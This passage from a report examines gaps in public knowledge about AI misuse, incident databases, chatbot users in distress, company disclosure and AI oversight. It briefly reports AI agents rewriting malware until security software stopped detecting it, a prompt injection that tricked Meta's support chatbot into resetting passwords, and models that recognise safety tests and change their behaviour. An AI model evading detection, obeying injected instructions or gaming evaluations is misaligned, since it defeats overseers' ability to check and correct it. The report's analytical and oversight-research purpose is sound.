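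The cases are specific enough to be useful. In one, a criminal broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The intruder also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A security team can learn from this case how quickly it would have to react.

Anthropic has to detect a case of misuse and then choose to publish it before the public reads about it. Its monitoring is more likely to catch careless users and the kinds of abuse it looks for. The company says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so routine fraud could be far more common and never appear.

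The same filters weaken any conclusion drawn from what is missing from the report. Only one case, of distillation, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful hacking work. That may explain the lack of cases, but the people misusing those models could also be better at hiding.

A count of bans has similar problems. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. To estimate the rate of abuse from that count, an outsider would need the number of active accounts, the share of abusive accounts that Anthropic catches and the share of bans that were mistakes. One person can also open many accounts, so the number of people banned may be lower than 832.

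Bans can rise while misuse falls if the company gets better at detecting abusive accounts. Suppose 1,000 accounts are abusive one year and the company catches 40% of them, so it bans 400. If only 800 are abusive the next year but the company catches 75% of them, it bans 600.

A company could estimate how many abusive accounts it misses by comparing two search methods. Suppose automatic filters find 500 abusive accounts, investigators working separately find 400, and 200 accounts are on both lists. The filters caught half of the accounts that investigators found. If they catch half of all abusive accounts, there are about 1,000. The true number is probably higher, because careless users are easy for both methods to find. Anthropic uses both automatic safeguards and investigators, so if it published the overlap, outsiders would learn more than they do from the total, provided the two searches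 were independent.

### Government, intelligence and military use

Governments use AI for ordinary office work, and some of this use is easy to find out about. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, which covers diplomacy, sanctions, crisis response and the use of force, Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue that the most consequential deployments are the least visible.

A state that uses AI has an incentive to hide which tasks it gives to AI and which models, data and tests it relies on, partly because an adversary could exploit their weaknesses. It is also reluctant to admit errors. The company that supplies the model faces commercial and contractual pressure to keep quiet about failures. When both stay silent, outsiders can't tell whether a system works, or whether several ministries and allies depend on the same model, so that their systems could all fail at once.

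This is a good reason to expect large gaps, but without a list of the hidden uses, nobody can test the claim that they are the most consequential. Pozniak and Sania also screened nearly 80,000 research records and found only 12 relevant papers. That is evidence that researchers rarely evaluate AI for foreign policy in public, but it doesn't show how much governments use it.

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified records on national defence or foreign policy, as well as suppliers' confidential commercial information. An agency can therefore refuse a request to see a contract to protect either operations or the vendor.

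One apparent case of state use did become public, because the developer caught it. Anthropic's September report describes a hacking group that it links to Russian state espionage. The group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries, embassies and drone makers. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. The group also redirected hotel guests' Wi-Fi traffic to its own servers, a method that Microsoft had described in July. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the attacks happened, but Anthropic's report is the only evidence that Claude was used in them.

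The group appeared in a threat report because it was breaking Anthropic's rules. A government using Claude within the terms of its contract would not appear in one. Threat reports therefore often cover states that the developer regards as hostile, but hardly ever its own government customers. Allison-Hope and Wallace mention further cases from the same report, including software in China for suppressing air defences and in Yemen for guiding weapons. These cases can't show whether such work is more common in those countries than among approved customers.

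Someone mapping the approved uses of a model can at least ask the developer whether it sells to military or intelligence agencies, directly or through a reseller, and which of its usual restrictions apply to those agencies.

### Combining partial sources

Each source covers a different part of the gap.

| Source | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company study | What people do on the products it covers | Other products, and the purpose behind a request |
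| Survey | Use of any product, including downloaded models, and who uses none | Uses that people forget or hide, and people who don't respond |
| Procurement records | That an organisation bought access | Whether anyone uses it, free accounts and classified contracts |
| Web traffic estimates | Roughly how popular chatbot sites are compared with each other | Mobile apps, APIs and downloaded models |

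To combine them, a mapmaker can work through five steps:

1. Write the question with a unit, a population and a period, such as "What share of messages to this company's models in 2026 were for work?"
2. List every way people reach the models, and note which source covers each one.
3. Compare only figures that count the same thing over the same period.
4. Give each uncovered route the lowest and highest value it could have, and calculate the range.
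5. Grade and date the answer like any other entry in the map.

The third step needs the most care. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that OpenAI's 2025 study classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations as about relationships and personal reflection, while other research found that therapy was a core use of chatbots. Both could be right, because a use can matter to many people and still make up a small share of conversations. If a fifth of users had such conversations one time in ten, these would be only 2% of all conversations.

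The fourth step shows how much the missing data matters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 70% of messages from individual accounts were unrelated to work. Suppose 30% of messages from individual accounts are for work, and these accounts send 80% of all messages. If nothing is known about the other 20%, the overall share for work lies between 24% and 44%. If business customers sent all of that 20%, and a survey showed that at least 90% of their messages were for work, the range would narrow to between 42% and 44%.

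Sources that seem to disagree may be counting different things. Managers made up 23% of the people in Anthropic's June survey, but management accounted for only 4% of logged Claude sessions. The survey counts people by their job and the logs count sessions by task, so when a manager asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula, the logs count it as a spreadsheet task. The survey is the better source on whether managers use Claude, and the logs are better on whether Claude does management work, though the survey reached only existing users and left out infrequent ones.

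## Counting harms that go unreported

Usage logs record what people ask a model to do, but not what happens to them afterwards. To learn about harm, researchers mostly use public incident databases, which cover all kinds of AI, from chatbots to robotaxis. The largest of the three main databases has more than ten times as many entries as either of the others, mainly because it collects different things.

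### How the three databases collect cases

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Volunteers send in links, mostly to news articles, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. Under AIID's guide for editors, an entry must concern a specific event that wouldn't have happened without the AI, and the harm must go beyond ordinary friction.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also reviews submissions from the public. Its scope is wider in one way, because it accepts controversies as well as incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) cites AIAAIC's entry on Adobe, which trained an image model on competitors' images. Whether that counts as an incident depends on the definition.

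The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates the work. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which led to harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm), and everything else. The models judge a summary of each event first and then the articles themselves.

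| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds cases | Volunteers and editors | Anyone, with review | Software that scans the news |
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm that involves AI | A "sudden" event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | An event or series of events in which AI leads to harm, or could |
| Size | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026; numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November | 905 incidents in May 2024 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026 |

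An entry's number is a poor guide to the total. AIAAIC already had an entry numbered 1449 when Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents.

The OECD's total needs even more care. The OECD accurately describes its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as a "media discourse monitor". In spring 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that the total consisted of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of the entries described no actual harm. In November the monitor listed as hazards a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The software had also filed *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (OECD, 2025) as an incident, although the entry recorded that no harm had occurred.

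### Why the counts follow the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record that survives, and get that record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. The losses compound, so if 70% of cases got through each filter, only about 12% would get through all six.

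The later filters depend on a small number of people. By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. In May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene, seven submitters accounted for more than 70% of the AIID's incidents, although one of the seven was the label "anonymous". The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times supplied the most reports. AIAAIC placed 47% of its incidents in the United States.

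A single editor's search can change which harms an incident database records. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The editor explains in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) that reports of fake election videos there led to a deliberate search back through local coverage, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search also suggests that the database normally misses many incidents, since the local press of many other countries might yield just as many cases.

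Language limits what the OECD monitor finds less than it used to. Before November 2024, the monitor drew on articles in English, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, while its recent entries include cases from Serbia, Türkiye and Bulgaria. But it can still find only incidents that news outlets report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches 1,901 incidents to companies' securities filings, cautions that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations.

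Heavy coverage can also make one case look like several. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and a later article is likely to enter as a new event, so a death and a lawsuit over it a year later may count as two events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, which came down to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and general articles.

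Trends in reported incidents are no easier to interpret than totals. Booth (2026) reported in TIME, based on the AIID, that AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That could mean AI became more dangerous, more people used it, or journalists wrote about it more. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this isn't evidence that AI is getting safer, because news about AI products and investment can grow for unrelated reasons.

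Companies could correct the record, but they seldom do. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had an official response.

### Harms the databases miss by design

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up over months or years is unlikely to appear in either. For example, someone who gradually loses the habit of thinking problems through without a chatbot has no single event to report. The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events", but its monitor still needs a news story to record an incident.

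Some people can't tell that AI harmed them. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant learns only that they were refused credit. Li and colleagues add that people often hide their use of AI at work or in their studies, so others may blame a person for a model's error.

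Harms that the parties settle privately also go unreported. If a family sues a company and then settles, the complaint may remain public, but if they settle before suing and the family agrees to keep quiet, journalists have no complaint to find. The AI Incident Database describes its contents as "public incidents", not as all known incidents.

The best illustration of these gaps is a study of AI incidents involving children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

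| Direct harm to the child | Incidents | Largest types |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and identity | 475 | Sexualised images (316), sexual exploitation (131) |
| Psychological | 409 | Compulsive use (79), self-harm (69) |
| Autonomy | 135 | Loss of rights or freedoms |
| Physical | 85 | Bodily injury |

Jiao and colleagues stress that this ranking shows which harms come to public attention, not which are most common. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The case was easy to report because it had identifiable victims, images that spread around the school, and a prosecutor to investigate. When a child slowly comes to depend on a chatbot, there may never be a comparable event to report. Jiao and colleagues also found no account in a child's own words, because every case had come through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company.

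Some of the harm types on the researchers' list had no cases, including desensitisation, a gradual change of the kind that incident reports would miss. But a category can also be empty because its cases were given a different label. "Anxiety / distress" had no cases, while a neighbouring category, "emotional distress", had 36. Anyone mapping blind spots should check for this kind of overlap before recording a harm as unmeasured.

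For private or gradual harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the services. They cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, chatbots designed for personal conversation. A follow-up could ask the same teenagers about sleep, friendships and dependence, even if nothing newsworthy had happened to them.

### Estimating cases that nobody recorded

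By comparing two separate searches, a company could estimate how many abusive accounts it misses. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for lists of incidents. The name comes from biologists, who mark the fish in one catch and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 50 appear on both. The first list caught 50 of the 150 incidents on the second, or a third. If it also caught a third of all incidents, there are 600 in total:

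200 × 150 / 50 = 600

Together the lists contain 200 + 150 − 50 = 300 different incidents, so about 300 are on neither. This estimate depends on four assumptions, all of which are doubtful for AI incident databases.

| Assumption | Problem with AI databases | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists cover the same kind of event over the same period | The OECD includes hazards, and AIAAIC includes controversies | Too high |
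| The researcher can match entries correctly | Titles differ, and one event may have several entries | Too high if matches are missed |
| Being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other | Both lists use the same newspapers | Too low |
| Every case is equally likely to appear | Deaths make the news more often than anxiety does | Too low |

The most serious problem is that the databases rely on the same newspapers. Suppose 2,000 harmful incidents occur, but the press covers only 600. Two databases independently pick 200 and 150 of those 600, with 50 in common. The formula then gives an estimate of 600 incidents in total, which is only the number the press covered. The other 1,400 could not appear on either list, so the overlap cannot be used to estimate them.

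If both databases are also more likely to include the most famous stories, they might share 100 incidents instead of 50. The estimate then falls to 300, only 50 more than the 250 different incidents already on the two lists. Some incidents also appear in both databases because one supplied them to the other. AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents by May 2024.

Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If a researcher overlooks half of the 50 shared incidents, the estimate doubles to 1,200. When the matching is careful and both lists use the same definition, an estimate from two news-based lists is best treated as a minimum. It would be better to pair a news-based list with cases from a different kind of source, such as hospital records or helpline calls.

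Medical researchers use the method to correct comparisons as well as totals. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) looks at ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded annual rate was 0.57 per 100,000 for those sent to the war and 0.38 for those who weren't. Adding the estimated missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio between them from 1.5 to 1.7. The estimated number of cases among those sent to the war ranged from 40 to 53, depending on the statistical model.

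AI databases could distort comparisons in the same way if, for example, journalists follow one chatbot more closely than another. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates unrecorded deaths as well as unrecorded incidents, because one incident can kill many people. An estimate of unreported AI harms would also need to count victims separately from incidents, since a single AIID entry can cover hundreds of victims.

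Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for AI incidents. The figures in the child study aren't enough to calculate one, because the formula requires the number of duplicates, and Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates and credited each case to a single database.

### Chatbot users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such estimates are rare, and these problems hardly appear in the databases.

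The number of people affected is the share multiplied by the number of users. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. That gives 800 million × 0.0015, or 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning, and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same totals. The two groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice.

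Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly figure would also be wrong. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people came back every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people every week.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated these shares in more than a year. At a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people, but the share may well have changed.

OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. For example, if its software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who were not in crisis, the weekly total would be about 800,000 people too high. Outsiders can't check the error rate, so the shares get the grade "stated".

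Compared with these figures, the databases contain almost nothing:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning or intent | About 1.2 million a week |
| AIID, 2025 | US cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it | 12 entries, six of them about individuals |
| OECD monitor, 2025 | The same | 77 entries, covering three individual cases |
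| AIID, added May–July 2026 | Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusions, violence or dangerous advice | 11 entries |

The databases record a much narrower and more serious group of cases, usually involving a death, an injury or a lawsuit. Lawsuits can reveal how a conversation developed over thousands of messages, which a statistic can't. In one case that Jiao and colleagues describe, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. They point out that no single message in such a relationship has to break a safety rule. But a lawsuit normally requires a serious injury, someone willing to sue and evidence of what the chatbot wrote, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed.

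The sources aren't fully independent either. Mengesha and colleagues counted between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm in the AIID's 12 entries for 2025. Nearly all came from two general entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's own statement about suicidal users, so using the total to check OpenAI's figures would partly mean comparing them with the company's own statement.

Neither source shows how much harm the chatbot caused. Many of the 1.2 million people would have been in crisis even if they had never used ChatGPT, and some may have felt better after using it. If the conversations made things worse for 1% of them and better for 2%, 12,000 people would have been harmed and 24,000 helped. OpenAI would report the same 0.15% if those percentages were reversed. A lawsuit can provide strong evidence about one person, but not about how many others the chatbot helped or harmed.

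Mengesha and colleagues went somewhat further and estimated how often chatbots reply badly. They multiplied the estimated number of US chatbot users by OpenAI's 0.15%, then by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests. They put that share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| US estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
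| Those with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad replies rose. An incident count can't separate those two changes. But the estimate assumes that 0.15% of users were at risk throughout and that every chatbot behaved like ChatGPT, so the number of conversations trebled only because the estimated number of users did. It also counts bad replies, which may not lead to injury.

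To measure injury, researchers would have to compare similar users who received different replies and find out what happened to them. A company creates such a comparison when it introduces a safer model gradually, but someone would still have to follow up with users who agreed to take part.

### What medicines and aviation suggest

Even in industries with reporting duties, most cases of some harms go unreported. Drug companies must pass on the reports of side effects they receive, but in many countries doctors and patients choose whether to report. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that, across 37 studies, the median share of adverse drug reactions that went unreported was 94%. Drug reporting systems have standard forms and trained observers, so AI incident databases that depend on volunteers and journalists are unlikely to capture a larger share of comparable harms.

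That doesn't justify multiplying the number of reported AI incidents by 17. Researchers can estimate under-reporting for a drug by comparing reports with hospital records, and they know roughly how many people take it. For most AI harms, they have neither comparable records nor a count of the people exposed. A chatbot may also change from one month to the next, unlike a drug.

Aviation has better records than AI because its accidents are hard to hide. Harm from a chatbot often happens on someone's phone, and the company holds the log. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry studies what went wrong.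 Richards and colleagues note that specialist teams investigate aviation incidents in detail, whereas the AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports.

How much underreporting matters depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list uses that include preventing a repeat, discovering new risks and pricing insurance. One detailed report can be enough to prevent a repeat, but an insurer needs to know how often the harm occurs. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports. Mandatory reports could supply a rate for a few clearly defined harms, while voluntary reports could reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to define. The incident reports that California now requires add little to public counts because they are confidential and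 cover only extreme cases.

Self-driving cars are the part of AI that most resembles aviation. American regulators require companies to report crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues classify these reports as direct measurement. A researcher could measure the reporting rate for this one sudden and visible kind of AI harm by checking what share of those crashes also appears in the AIID. The rate for private harms, such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot, is almost certainly lower.

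## Why company disclosure leaves gaps in place

Developers hold logs, test results and internal records that would fill many of the gaps described so far. AI companies' transparency scores show that they don't publish all of this information, although a well-known result in the economics of information implies that they should do so without being forced. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. If customers assume that a company withholding information has something bad to hide, the best companies will disclose theirs to set themselves apart, then the next best, until every company has done so.

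### Why silence shouldn't pay

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false advertising.

Suppose each AI company has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally common. Each company knows its own score and can prove it for free. If they all stay silent, customers can only assume the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The companies still silent average 25, so every company above 25 gains by publishing too. The silent companies' average falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on until only a company that scores zero has nothing to gain.

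In Milgrom's proof, no company will accept a rating below its true score, because it can prove the score. And if customers judge correctly on average, they can't overrate one company without underrating another. So every company is rated at its true score, even if it discloses nothing.

### Where the argument breaks down

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much silence each change allows:

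| What changes | Who stays silent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody with anything to gain |
| Publishing costs a company 10 points | Companies that score below 20 |
| Half of customers don't notice silence and assume a score of 50 | Companies that score below 33 |
| One company in five has never measured its safety | Those companies, and the others that score below 31 |
| Nobody can check a claim | It no longer matters, because customers ignore what companies claim |

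Publishing could take staff time, give away a secret or raise the risk of being sued. Suppose the loss is equivalent to 10 points, so a company that scores 20 ends up with 10 if it publishes. If every company below 20 stays silent, customers give silent companies their average score, which is also 10. The company at 20 therefore does equally well either way, and any company below it does better by staying silent. In this example the cut-off is always twice the loss from publishing. If the loss is 30 points, even a company that scores 59 would stay silent, so silence is weaker evidence of a serious problem when the loss is larger.

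The model assumes that the salesman can't lie, so its result depends on claims being checkable. If any company could claim a score of 90 without proof, a company that really scored 90 would gain nothing by saying so. Milgrom points out that the result also assumes buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An outside test can confirm a company's published score, but it is much harder to confirm that the company has no other results.

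Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the best few, and a careful buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a developer ran 50 comparable tests and published ten, a reader should assume that the other 40 went no better than the weakest of the ten.

Many readers don't infer enough from a company's silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which a sender held private information and could choose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' expectations of receivers were accurate on average. People who read about AI rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a company left out of a system card. A VoxEU column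 on these experiments concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. One way would be a standard form on which an empty box is easy to notice.

A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know the answer. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers hold back facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell a manager with bad news from a manager with no news. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have never measured their safety. About 25 of the other 80 score below 31 and can stay silent too, because customers can't tell them from the 20. Customers then rate all 45 silent companies at about 31, which overrates the 25 and, on average, underrates the 20.

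The same uncertainty lets an AI company test in private, publish good results and withhold bad ones. Requiring companies to report every result removes that advantage, but it works best alongside a requirement to test, because companies may otherwise avoid testing.

### What companies tell investors

American securities law is the best test of whether mandatory disclosure captures harms. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in regular filings, and they may be liable for misstatements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A risk of harm to other people is therefore material only if it could also hurt the company.

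*Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 study by Simeon Allmendinger and colleagues, compares 18,229 of these filings with 9,001 incidents from the three main incident databases. The filings came from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample. For each incident, the researchers then checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

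Most incidents were excluded because they involved no company that files with the SEC. Another 329 lacked a filing either before or after the incident, which left 1,901.

| When the company disclosed this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and after it | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type before or afterwards.

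Across the whole sample, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors, malfunctions and security flaws, but for only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that victims of discrimination or privacy violations can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, whereas harm to society as a whole rarely gives any one person a claim. The fraud incidents support this explanation. Companies failed to disclose the risk type for 42% of them, and most involved someone misusing an AI system to cheat a third party, who bore the loss.

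A company's size also affects what it discloses. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only eight of its 150 incidents. One injured worker or misleading answer may be too small, relative to Amazon's business, to matter to an investor.

Even the incidents that count as disclosed often had only a vague warning. In a sample, almost half of the valid matches between incidents and warnings relied on a general statement, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed". In January 2026, Meta told investors about risks from AI agents, including prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds an AI system misleading instructions. In April, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into resetting passwords and took over Instagram accounts. Meta revised its warning in the next filing but added nothing about this type of risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

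Disclosure has improved overall, but hardly at all for social harms. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies seem to have been responding more to general concern about AI after the release of ChatGPT than to their own mistakes. Only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a type of risk came within a year of a similar incident at the same company.

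The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social harms with no matching disclosure fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to the news media. Companies still disclosed social harms less often than system failures, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

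The study also covers only companies that file with the SEC, so it leaves out OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. And it can't show whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or had a cost that the company failed to disclose.

A company can leave a risk undisclosed without breaking the law. Investors generally can't sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. But a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened, and the SEC has settled charges of this kind with Facebook and others. Silence can therefore be legally safer than a half-truth, which gives companies another reason not to disclose risks.

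Filings can still change what companies do. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. For AI, Allmendinger and colleagues suggest fining companies for harm to others, which would make the harm matter to investors, or requiring "double materiality", under which companies must also report their effects on other people. Fines would be the stronger incentive, but authorities can only fine a company for harm that someone has detected.

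### Three reasons data-disclosure laws fail

A law can require disclosure for the public's benefit and still achieve little. Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in laws on training data: lawmakers assume that the required disclosures will serve their aims, that companies will disclose accurately, and that disclosure will change what companies do.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 shows how the first assumption can fail. An early version required "a description" of the training data. After critics raised concerns about feasibility and trade secrets, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary", and later let companies give the amount of data as a range. OpenAI's notice under the law closely resembles the sentence that earned the company no point on the Stanford index, but adds that OpenAI also uses synthetic data. Anthropic's notice is the most detailed of those Shen and colleagues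 examined, but they conclude that none is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

Enforcement is weak too. AB 2013 puts no agency in charge of enforcing it, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition. Penalties under that law are at most $2,500 per violation, far below the EU's maximum fines. An honest notice could also help someone sue the company for copyright infringement, so the company might prefer to risk the small penalty. A labelling law may achieve little without enforcement, as with food labels in the US, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

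Even accurate disclosure may not change anything. For it to work, customers have to understand it, have a better product to switch to, and put enough pressure on the company to improve. Americans who take out a federal home loan can face 50 disclosure forms, too many for most borrowers to absorb. If every model that writes well has to be trained on copyrighted text, a customer who objects has no alternative. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting than for leaving it out.

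Shen and colleagues therefore recommend disclosures that journalists, academics and nonprofits can interpret for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab's grades for European training-data summaries are an example of such interpretation. Reporters and regulators can also use documents that no customer reads, so disclosure can be useful even when the public isn't interested.

### Six forms of opacity

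Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that better disclosure wouldn't help with some kinds of opacity. The paper compares six ways of governing AI or similar technologies and draws one form of opacity from each.

| Form | Why outsiders can't see | Example | Can disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The company keeps a secret that experts could understand | A commercial formula that US courts use to predict reoffending | Yes |
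| Complexity | There is too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA | Partly |
| Regulatory | Technical bodies turn words like "fairness" into detailed standards | Standards for the EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | No method of verification exists | Inspectors can count nuclear centrifuges, but not what an AI model is able to do | No |
| Adversarial | The system notices a test and changes its behaviour | Models that recognise safety evaluations | No |
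| Self-referential | The company sets the rules, runs the tests and judges the results | Voluntary safety commitments | No |

Rost is inconsistent about epistemic opacity. In the paper's table, disclosure doesn't cure it, as noted above, but the text groups it with the forms of opacity that respond to changes in information or institutions. The table is more convincing, because a test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find the ability doesn't prove the model lacks it, even if the results are published.

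The "yes" for proprietary opacity is too optimistic for frontier AI. An expert who obtained the court formula could work through it, but a disclosed parameter count or training-data summary is only the company's claim until someone checks it. Self-referential opacity may be easier to cure than it looks, because a law can require outside scrutiny. Illinois will do this in a limited way when its audits begin in 2028.

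These ratings of six cases come from one author, Rost, who presents the patterns as hypotheses. The most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest oversight institutions, so the comparison can't show whether capability or weak oversight causes the problem. The categories can still help anyone mapping the gaps to judge whether a document could ever fill each empty cell.

### What developers can't see in their own models

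Some cells stay empty because developers lack the information too. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on how people detect unwanted behaviour in AI systems. The report draws on existing research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities.

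Developers can watch what a model does, read its written reasoning, examine its internal computations, and read the messages AI systems send one another. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, these methods largely work well on today's models. But they depend on features that future models may not have, such as doing much of their reasoning in text people can read and having only a limited ability to game tests.

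The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Some are already visible, such as models recognising when they are being tested. Others would arise only if model designs changed, for example if models reasoned entirely in hidden internal states. Taylor and colleagues find that newer methods, including those that examine a model's internal workings, aren't yet mature enough to make up for these losses. The experts disagreed about how likely some of the changes are, and about how much developers learn from scenarios staged to tempt a model into misbehaving. The report is good evidence that informed people expect oversight to weaken, but it doesn't measure a decline.

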